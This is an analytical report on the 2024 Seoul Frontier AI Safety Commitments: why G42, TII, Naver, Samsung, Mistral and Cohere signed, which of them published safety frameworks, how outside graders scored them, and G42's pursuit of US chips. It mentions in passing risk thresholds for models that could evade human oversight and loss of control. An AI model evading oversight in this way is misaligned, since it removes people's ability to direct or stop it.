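# Why Gulf, Korean, French and Canadian companies signed the 2024 Seoul AI safety commitments

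## What did the companies promise at Seoul, and what could they gain by it?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or "Seoul commitments", are voluntary promises by AI developers to guard against severe harm from their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Each also promised not to build or release a model if it could not reduce the risks to a level it had declared tolerable in advance.

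Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. One, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese. The other six came from four countries with much smaller AI industries: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada.

Signing changed little for some of the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies of this kind before the summit, as METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The commitments drew on those three policies, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. None of the six companies from the Gulf, Korea, France and Canada had such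 a policy. They took on a new task that no law required, following a pattern their larger competitors had designed.

### The summit and the list of signatories

Seoul was the second in a series of government summits on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It was smaller and billed as a "mini summit", according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, led a video meeting of leaders on 21 May, where a select group of company representatives presented their safety measures. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The hosts had added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the safety agenda, and CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted it.

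The companies' commitments are separate from the texts that governments issued at the summit. Ten countries and the European Union signed the main government text, the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* reproduces. The two host governments announced the companies' commitments, but only the companies made the promises in them.

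On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies to the list, bringing it to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The next summit, which was the deadline for publishing a framework, opened in Paris three days later. Some later accounts, including *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), describe all twenty as having signed in Seoul. The six companies in this report were among the original sixteen.

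### The six companies

**G42** is an Abu Dhabi holding company. Its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Five weeks before the summit, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. G42's best-known model was Jais, a language model for Arabic and English that it built with the American chip company Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university.

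**The Technology Innovation Institute** (TII) is a research body that the Abu Dhabi government funds and runs through its Advanced Technology Research Council. It makes the Falcon models, which anyone may download. It released Falcon 2 11B, then the latest, about a week before the summit.

**Naver** is a publicly traded South Korean internet company that runs the country's leading search portal. Its main model in 2024 was HyperCLOVA X, which it trained with particular attention to Korean.

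**Samsung Electronics**, also South Korean and publicly traded, makes phones and memory chips. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, is a member of the founding family. Samsung used its own AI models, called Samsung Gauss, mainly in its products and among its staff.

**Mistral AI** is a Paris start-up founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers and funded largely by venture capital, much of it American. In 2024 it offered some models, such as Mixtral, for free download and sold a stronger one, Mistral Large, directly and through Microsoft's cloud.

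**Cohere** is a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, with Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce among its investors. Its main models in the spring of 2024 were Command R and Command R+.

Some press lists misplaced Cohere. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted it with Mistral as a European signatory, while Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, correctly listed it as Canadian. The error matters a little because the commitments give a role to the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Cohere is the Canadian government.

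The differences in ownership matter more. TII is a state body, so its motives are hard to tell apart from Abu Dhabi's. G42 is a private company led by a serving official. The other four answer to private investors, even if they hope for favours from their governments.

### The text they signed

The commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), consist of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. They also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses; protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft; rewarding outsiders who report flaws; and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

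Paragraph I commits each company to assessing the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, it should also consider tests by outsiders, including the company's home government.

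Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used, provided that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. For instance, a company might set a threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It would then need a test for that ability and a plan for what to do if a model passes.

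Paragraphs III and IV cover that plan. The company describes how it will keep risk below the threshold, for example by changing how the model behaves or securing its weights. It also says what it will do if a model's risk reaches the threshold. It will continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no measure is enough, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

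This last promise made most of the headlines and is strongly worded, but its force depends on paragraph II, because the company itself sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this "problematic" in remarks that Jackson reports, and wanted institutions to set the thresholds on behalf of the people affected. A developer that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop anything. The main check on this is the duty to explain the choice of thresholds, which works only if outsiders read the explanation and object.

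The remaining paragraphs concern organisation and openness. In paragraph V the companies agree to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to contribute to international standards and good practice. In paragraph VI they agree to make someone at the company responsible for the commitments and provide the resources to meet them. In paragraph VII they promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Paragraph VIII commits each company to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in its risk assessments, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

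The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, so long as they announce the change and give reasons.

The deadline was the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, so the original signatories had almost nine months. There was no penalty for missing it, and the text names no office to receive the frameworks or judge their quality. "I didn't see any mention of consequences," Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson. In *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly reported asking the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and pointed to the range of countries on the list.

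Before Seoul, four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Such promises are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the frameworks of twelve developers, found the commitments in them too vague to determine whether companies had kept them. Outsiders can easily check only whether a framework exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a public tally, which lists frameworks for severe risks from G42, Naver and Cohere but not from the other three companies.

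### Two clauses that matter for the six

The promises cover only frontier AI, which the commitments define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails the leaders can therefore argue that it has no frontier model, so it has nothing to assess and no thresholds to monitor.

Some of the six could reasonably have made this argument. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon 2* (2024) announcement compared TII's new Falcon 2 11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, with Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B. Both were small models designed to run cheaply. Meta already offered a much larger version of Llama 3, and neither Meta nor Google would have presented its small model as its best. Judging by the rivals TII chose, its newest model was some way behind the frontier when TII signed.

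It is less clear that the argument excuses a company from publishing a framework. The promise to publish is in the preamble, and the signatories make it as organisations, whatever models they have. The hosts read it as binding on all of them. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, stated that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks". But the framework is supposed to show how a company handles its frontier models, and a company without any could argue that it has nothing to show. The text does not settle the point. It also gives no measure of "most advanced" and appoints nobody to judge, so each signatory decides for itself whether it is at the frontier, which moves with every major release.

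The British announcement described the sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". A signatory that later argued that its models were too weak to count would avoid the obligations but weaken its claim to that description.

The other clause concerns home governments, which the text mentions repeatedly and defines as the government of the country where an organisation has its headquarters. A company's risk assessments may draw on its home government's evaluations, and that government should have input into the company's thresholds "as appropriate". The thresholds should align with international agreements the government is party to, and the government may receive information that the public does not.

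The home governments of the six companies are those of the UAE, South Korea, France and Canada, and this probably made signing easier. Mistral, for example, could look to the French government and did not have to accept British or American views on which risks are intolerable. In the Gulf, however, the "trusted actor" would hardly be an outside check, because TII would be consulting the state that owns it, and G42 would be consulting a government whose national security adviser is G42's chairman.

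Twenty companies consulting half a dozen governments could also end up with thresholds that do not match. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, warned in the British announcement that thresholds need to be interoperable. On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds, for example for models that could help people obtain biological or chemical weapons or that could evade human oversight. Jackson lists the UAE, South Korea, France and Canada among the signatories.

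### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Three of the six companies commented in the British announcement. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, said he was proud to join a "coalition" and spoke of collective responsibility. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, was "delighted to join the other global AI players" and to help set a direction for the technology. Aidan Gomez of Cohere thanked the hosts but then took a different line from the other two, discussed later. The announcement did not quote Naver, Samsung or Mistral, although Samsung's chairman spoke at the summit by video. Such remarks are weak evidence of motive, since companies write them for publication, and none of the six is known to have disclosed its internal reasons for signing. What the companies did afterwards is better evidence, provided one first works out what each explanation predicts.

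**American partnerships and chips.** Developers train large models on advanced chips, most of which are designed in the United States. In 2024, exporting such chips to the UAE required a licence from the US Commerce Department, while exporting them to South Korea, France or Canada generally did not. G42 also had to satisfy a new American shareholder, Microsoft, whose investment came with a binding agreement on the secure and responsible development of AI. The two companies had drawn up the agreement in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Signing a public safety pledge alongside Microsoft, Google and OpenAI would have fitted well with that agreement.

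If this was the motive, the company should have published a framework written for American readers. It should contain a lot about security, including who can reach the chips, who can copy the weights, and whether the company obeys American trade law. The company should have given new assurances around the time of licence decisions. Its interest in severe risks should also have followed Washington's, fading if American officials came to care only about keeping chips out of Chinese hands.

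**Standing as a national champion.** A national champion is a company that a state favours with money, contracts or political support as its representative in an industry. Many governments now want sovereign AI, meaning AI built or controlled at home to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Appearing on a short list with OpenAI and Google helps a company present itself as the natural provider. Abu Dhabi was thinking in these terms that same month. Gulf News' *UAE-based TII releases new Falcon AI model to challenge Meta, OpenAI* reported a senior official's claim that Falcon 2 proved the emirate was a "serious player" in the global AI race.

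A company with this motive would advertise its signature at home, link safety to the national language and culture, and bid for public contracts. It would be reluctant to use the excuse that its models lag behind the frontier. Whether it published a framework would depend on its government, which would want one if it valued a reputation for safety but might prefer to leave the company unconstrained if it wanted to move quickly. Because either outcome could fit the motive, this explanation is harder to refute than the others, and it needs evidence of what the home government was asking for at the time.

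Signing could also give the companies a voice in international rules. Voluntary practice often turns into standards and then into law, and several people quoted in the British announcement expected that to happen with these commitments. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, thought they would speed up work on shared standards. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. The newsletter article *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* took the fact that a second summit was held as a sign that public and private interests wanted "at least a seat at the table".

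Gomez's comment reads like an early use of such a seat, because it argued for a different emphasis from the document he had signed. He welcomed the growing attention to what he called the most pressing concerns, and named misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. None of these is the sort of catastrophe that the thresholds are mainly for. He then urged people to focus first on the risks most likely to cause problems.

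A company that wanted influence would attend later summits, work with standards bodies and government safety institutes, and take a position on the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. It would probably publish a framework arguing for its own view of which risks matter, since a company that ignores the existing rules has little standing to propose better ones. It might also sign related pledges. Naver, Samsung and Cohere did so the next day, when they joined the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge described in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). If a company signed the commitments and then did nothing further, that would count heavily against influence as its motive.

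**The hosts asked, and signing required little at first.** This explanation is plausible, though it is the dullest of the five. The British announcement states that the two governments had "secured" the commitments, and its headline emphasises that the signatories came from several continents. Hosts who wanted a global list had good reason to approach companies outside America, and South Korea had a particular reason to want Naver and Samsung on it. A refusal by either would have embarrassed their president at his own summit. Signing cost no money, carried no legal duty and left the companies nine months to think about the rest. Companies had also grown used to such requests. A Star Tribune report recalled the 2023 White House pledges when it described commitments of this type as "lofty-sounding but non-binding", and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*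 (2025) notes that Canada introduced its own voluntary code in 2023.

If this account is right, a company would probably do very little after May 2024. It would publish nothing, a thin document just before the deadline, or an older document under a new title, and it would not revise what it had published. This account alone would not explain a detailed framework that the company kept up to date.

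**The company cared about the risks.** Executives may have meant what they said. Lee Jae-yong told the summit that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation", and we need not assume he was insincere. We can test this explanation by checking whether a company took on burdens that nobody was forcing on it. A company that cared would test its models for dangerous abilities before release and set thresholds definite enough that a model could fail them. It would address both misuse, where people use a model to do serious harm, and loss of control, where a system acts in ways that humans can no longer direct or stop. It would have staff for this work, and at some point it might delay or withhold a product.

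None of the six had a detailed policy before Seoul, but this is only slight evidence against this explanation, because by METR's count Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had none either. A company that sincerely believed its models were too weak to be dangerous would also do little, but it could be expected to say so openly and to name the capability that would change its mind.

These motives can overlap. G42 might want American chips because its government wants sovereign AI, which would make the chips and the national standing a single aim. A company might sign because the host asked and later discover that customers like to see a framework. Different motives can also lead to the same behavior. A company that published a framework might have wanted chips, influence or safety, and one that published nothing might have signed as a courtesy to the hosts or had a government that did not mind whether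 it published. When a company did publish, the framework's date and the risks it covers are better evidence of its motives than the fact that the framework exists.

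## Which of the six kept the promise to publish a safety framework?

Three of the six companies published a framework that deals with severe risks. Naver did so in mid-2024, within months of signing. G42 and Cohere followed in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Samsung published a document called an AI Safety Framework, but it concerns AI that runs on consumer devices and doesn't cover severe risks. Mistral and TII did not publish a framework.

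METR's public list contained twelve policies in December 2025. METR named Mistral and TII among six signatories that had not yet published one, and mentioned Samsung's document in a separate note.

| Company | Document | Date | Does it cover severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Yes: biological threats and cyberattacks |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Yes: loss of control, and misuse such as making biochemical weapons |
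| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | In part: malware and child sexual exploitation, alongside discrimination and insecure code |
| Samsung | AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | No: toxicity, bias, privacy and security in on-device AI |
| Mistral | None as of June 2026 | – | – |
| TII | None as of December 2025 | – | – |

### The three that fell short

Samsung is the hardest company to classify. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks". Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* describes how staff check training data, test models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and attack them in an isolated environment to find weaknesses. It sets no threshold for intolerable risk and contains no promise to hold back a model.

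In March 2025 METR described Samsung's document, along with one from IBM, as a similar text published in response to the Seoul commitments. Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a web page last updated on 26 June 2026, instead presents the framework as fulfilling the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the only framework it offers is the on-device one.

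The record is clearer for Mistral, which signed at Seoul but had not published a framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, for which the nonprofit has outside experts grade nine leading AI companies, ranks Mistral last overall. On 5 August 2026 Mistral introduced Shieldstral, a small safety model that developers can use to screen text and images against rules they write themselves, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). Developers may find it useful, but it does not show which dangerous abilities Mistral tests for or what result would stop a release.

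TII's public remarks about safety are general. Computer Weekly quotes Ray O Johnson, as the institute's chief executive, on Abu Dhabi's focus on research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The article describes research on safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks, but TII could do this research without having a policy on its own models. No evidence has come to light that TII has published such a policy since METR's December 2025 list.

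### The deadline and what happened after it

G42 published its safety framework four days before the Paris summit opened. It explicitly tied the framework to the Seoul commitments, according to *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), an Emirati state news agency report carried by Aletihad. Several American companies published no earlier than G42. xAI's first version was a draft dated 20 February, ten days after the summit began.

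The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded all sixteen original signatories that month. In a press release, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025), it announced that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The group named Mistral among the companies that fell short. It judged the whole promise, including how definite the thresholds were, so a company could publish a framework on time and still fail.

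METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, so no other company published one in those nine months. The summit seems to have been the main source of pressure, and after it ended, companies that had published nothing had no new deadline.

### Did American companies do better?

Twenty companies have now made the commitments, including four that joined in February 2025. METR lists published frameworks from nine of the eleven American companies, three of the six from the Gulf, Korea, France and Canada, and none of the three from China. The two American exceptions are Inflection AI, which published nothing, and IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices.

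The American rate is higher, but the numbers are small. At that rate, five of the six would have published instead of three. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in five. Three of the American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had also written their policies before the summit. Without them, the American rate is six out of eight.

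Legislation does not explain the difference. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, but all nine American companies had published at least a draft by March 2025, and the state did not pass the law until that September.

The Chinese figure is even weaker evidence. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the Paris summit and could hardly have written a framework in time. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had the same nine months as the other original signatories, but the Future of Life Institute found that it still had no published framework in June 2026.

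The strength of a company's models poorly explains which companies published a framework. Mistral had not published one, although the Future of Life Institute selected it as one of nine leading companies to grade in 2026. G42, Naver and Cohere had all published, and the institute selected none of them. Weaker models could explain why TII had not published, since a developer far behind the frontier can argue that it has nothing to assess.

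### How much is in the three frameworks?

METR checked each of the twelve policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment. By METR's December 2025 count, G42's framework contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's contains five and Cohere's four.

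Some of the gaps concern the promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Naver's framework but none for halting development, and it found neither in Cohere's. Cohere therefore met the deadline with a document that omits the best-known Seoul promise. METR also found no capability thresholds in either framework, but this is less clearly a breach because the commitments also allow other kinds of threshold.

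SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, put numbers on the differences. Its researchers graded the same twelve frameworks in December 2025, in the study mentioned earlier that found the companies' commitments too vague to check. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally:

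- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and whether it has worked out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had reached the limit.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards it will use, and how it will monitor whether they still work.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the public is told.

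A framework got 0% for a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. The researchers could also award 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90%. They gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important, and scored firm commitments ("we will") higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

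| Score | G42 | Naver | Cohere | Median of the twelve | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24% | 10% | 8% | 18% | 34% | 33% |
| Risk identification | 17% | 7% | 7% | 16% | 26% | 32% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 18% | 7% | 5% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 8% | 12% | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 38% | 18% | 7% | 20% | 49% | 35% |

G42 came third, ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), both of which have far more experience with advanced models. This was largely because of its governance score, which was second only to Anthropic's. It was barely above the median on risk identification and analysis. Naver came second to last, though it was close to the median on governance. Cohere came last and was below the median on every dimension.

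Anthropic got 100% on the criterion for how often a company tests its models, because it was the only company to set a schedule both in calendar time and by the growth in computing power used for training. Naver got 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less because they committed to no regular schedule. Naver did better on this criterion than most of its American competitors. It scored lower on other criteria, including 0% for security measures, because its framework describes none.

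Cohere's result is similarly uneven. It had the highest mark of the twelve for explaining how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity, but 0% for monitoring whether its models are approaching a dangerous level of capability. G42 had the highest mark for stating how secure a model must be at each level of capability, with 90% to OpenAI's 10%.

### How far to trust the scores

G42's third place is open to question because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in a footnote. They may have graded it fairly, but a company will tend to do well if its advisers and examiners agree on what a good framework contains. METR's count of elements also puts G42's framework among the most complete, which is some reassurance, although METR too offers developers help with such policies. It seems safe to conclude that G42's framework is fuller than Naver's or Cohere's, but much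 less certain that it is better than Google DeepMind's.

The researchers also describe their criteria as aspirational and think low scores may be natural in a field this young. They calculated that a company combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%, so Naver's 10% does not mean that it has done a tenth of what anyone could reasonably expect in 2025. Small differences between scores also mean little, because the graders had to decide, for instance, whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion. Such decisions could easily account for the two points between Naver and Cohere, but probably not for the fourteen between G42 and Naver.

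A more basic limit is that SaferAI graded only what the companies wrote. A company might take more care than it promises, or it might break its promises. The researchers give xAI, which is not one of the six, as an example of the second. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to be useful. G42's score is therefore evidence of how carefully its framework was written, but only weak evidence of how G42 treats its models.

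### What the split can show about motive

The six companies' behaviour in the nine months after signing at least partly distinguishes their motives, which their signatures cannot do because all six signed the same text on the same day.

Mistral and TII behaved as expected of companies that signed because the hosts asked and they had nothing to lose by it. Samsung more or less did too, producing a short document about its existing practices in time for the summit. Cohere might belong with them, given the timing and the low score, but it did at least write something about its own view of risk. Naver does not fit this account well. It published months before the framework was due, when nobody was yet scoring the companies. G42 does not fit either, since it could have met the deadline with a much thinner document. It brought in outside experts, which suggests either real interest in the subject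 or a wish to satisfy readers who could tell a good framework from a bad one.

Revisions may also be a sign that a company takes its framework seriously. METR's list shows updates to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none to those of G42, Naver or Cohere. This is only weak evidence against those three, because the list omits Meta's July 2025 revision and may have missed others.

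The two pairs of companies from the same country are more informative. Naver and Samsung are both Korean, and the Korean government, which was hosting the summit, had the same reason to want both to do well. Only Naver published a framework on severe risks. Government pressure may explain why both companies signed, but it cannot explain why only one published. The difference between their businesses might explain that, since Naver sells access to a large general-purpose model and Samsung mostly puts AI into its own devices.

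The contrast is sharper in the UAE, where G42 published a framework and TII did not. Both are based in Abu Dhabi, are close to the ruling family's government, and worked under the same American restrictions on advanced chips. If either the emirate's wishes or the chip rules had been enough to produce a framework, TII should have published one too. Unlike TII, G42 had an agreement with Microsoft, which gave it a further reason to publish.

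## Did G42 sign to secure Microsoft's money and American chips?

G42 probably had American chips in mind when it signed at Seoul, but there is little sign that signing helped it get any. Microsoft had announced its investment in G42 five weeks earlier, so the signature cannot have secured that money. It is more plausible that G42 had already committed itself to American technology and signed because this was an easy way to look trustworthy in Washington.

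### G42's break with China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries because officials feared that Chinese buyers would obtain chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). From October 2023, American companies needed a licence to ship their best chips to Abu Dhabi. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that much of the worry was about G42.

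G42 had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that helped build its infrastructure, and with Beijing Genomics Institute. The American government has blacklisted both. These details come from *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats that attacks the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE. The report adds that American officials once considered putting G42 on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without special permission. A listing would have threatened the survival of a company that wanted to train large models.

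G42 chose the American side in late 2023, cutting its business ties with Chinese firms that November, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December, "We cannot work with both sides," according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate entirely from China, and the Senate Democrats cite press reports that the company moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm to disguise its ties to the country. By the spring of 2024, G42 had given up valuable suppliers but still needed to repair its reputation.

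### The Microsoft deal and its conditions

Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024 and put its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. The investment came with a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which governs how the two companies comply with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans* lists similar subjects, with cybersecurity and export controls near the top. The deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

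Responsible AI was therefore part of G42's bargain with the Americans before the Seoul summit. G42 and Microsoft both signed the commitments on 21 May.

In September, Microsoft and G42 announced two centres in Abu Dhabi. One, which they jointly founded and funded, would develop good practice in responsible AI for the Middle East and the Global South. The other was a branch of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, which applies AI to problems such as food security. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), G42 was also adopting Microsoft's responsible-AI policies "in connection with our partnership" and with the promises made to the American and Emirati governments. Those policies required red-teaming and cybersecurity plans for model training, which overlap with the good practices the Seoul signatories affirmed.

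This is the closest thing to a stated motive that has come to light. It shows that G42 adopted at least some of its safety practices because of the partnership, but not that it signed the Seoul commitments for the same reason. The announcement does not mention the commitments.

The announcement also shows how much G42 was doing to satisfy Washington by other means. G42 had stopped doing business with anyone on the American government's combined list of restricted parties. A joint compliance committee met every quarter, staff from the two companies reviewed progress every week, and both governments oversaw the assurance agreement. A voluntary pledge with no penalty was minor by comparison. G42 may have signed because the pledge fitted what it was already doing for the Americans, or the pledge may have been too minor to play a part in its plans for chips.

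### Two years of chip negotiations

The American export rules changed several times after Seoul, and G42 had to persuade two administrations. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, created a scheme that let vetted foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Officials would work with the data centres and their host governments on the safety and security of the technology.

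The Biden administration went further in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped what the UAE could buy. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule was meant to give access to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". This is the closest official link between safety and chips that has come to light. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights, so a company hoping for good treatment had reason to show that it could protect them.

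G42 published its safety framework just over three weeks after the rule took effect, and SaferAI rated the framework's model security requirements highly. Both facts fit the theory that G42 was writing for American officials, though the Paris deadline is a simpler explanation for the date.

G42 may have written the framework for the officials who drafted the Diffusion Rule, but President Trump had already taken office, and in May 2025 his administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That month the American and Emirati governments agreed on a technology partnership. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reported that the partnership allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. But older rules still required American approval for each sale, and approvals came slowly.

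American companies got approval before G42. The Commerce Department granted Microsoft licences in September under what the company called "stringent" safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (Fortune, 2025). In October the department approved more exports to the UAE, reportedly for American companies such as Oracle but not for G42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, and its executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask for chips.

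In response, a G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security frameworks specifically to meet and exceed licence conditions, and to give verifiable assurance that nobody could divert or misuse the chips. Semafor reported that G42 used only Western hardware in its Emirati data centres, to avoid hidden Chinese access, and kept the computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, through which an attacker might get in. The company screened customers, staff and visitors, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centres. It also watched for changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

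The last measure comes closest to AI safety as the Seoul commitments define it, because it is a way to detect that somebody is building a powerful model. But it monitors customers, whereas G42 pledged in Seoul to assess its own models. Semafor's account of G42's case mentions neither the pledge nor the safety framework, although they should have been most useful at that moment.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Days before, a Microsoft executive had predicted that meeting the American terms on cybersecurity and physical security would lay the groundwork for such approvals (Semafor, *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). The first chips under the May 2025 agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, two years after the Seoul commitments.

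These events are good evidence that G42 badly wanted chips and shaped its conduct to get them. They are much weaker evidence about why it signed the pledge, because almost everything G42 is known to have offered the Americans was about who could access the hardware.

### What Washington said it was rewarding

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November 2025 approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The details were not public, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, called for their release. The requirements could therefore have covered testing models for dangerous abilities.

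The Seoul pledge probably did not matter. In the same statement, the department also approved Humain of Saudi Arabia for the same number of chips on the same stated conditions, and Humain is not among the twenty companies that have made the Seoul commitments. If the pledge had mattered, G42 would probably have received more chips than Humain, or easier terms.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington (Al Otaiba, 2025) attributed the approval to sustained engagement between the two governments and to confidence built through their work on technology and national security. He then listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip manufacturing, and he did not credit safety policies either.

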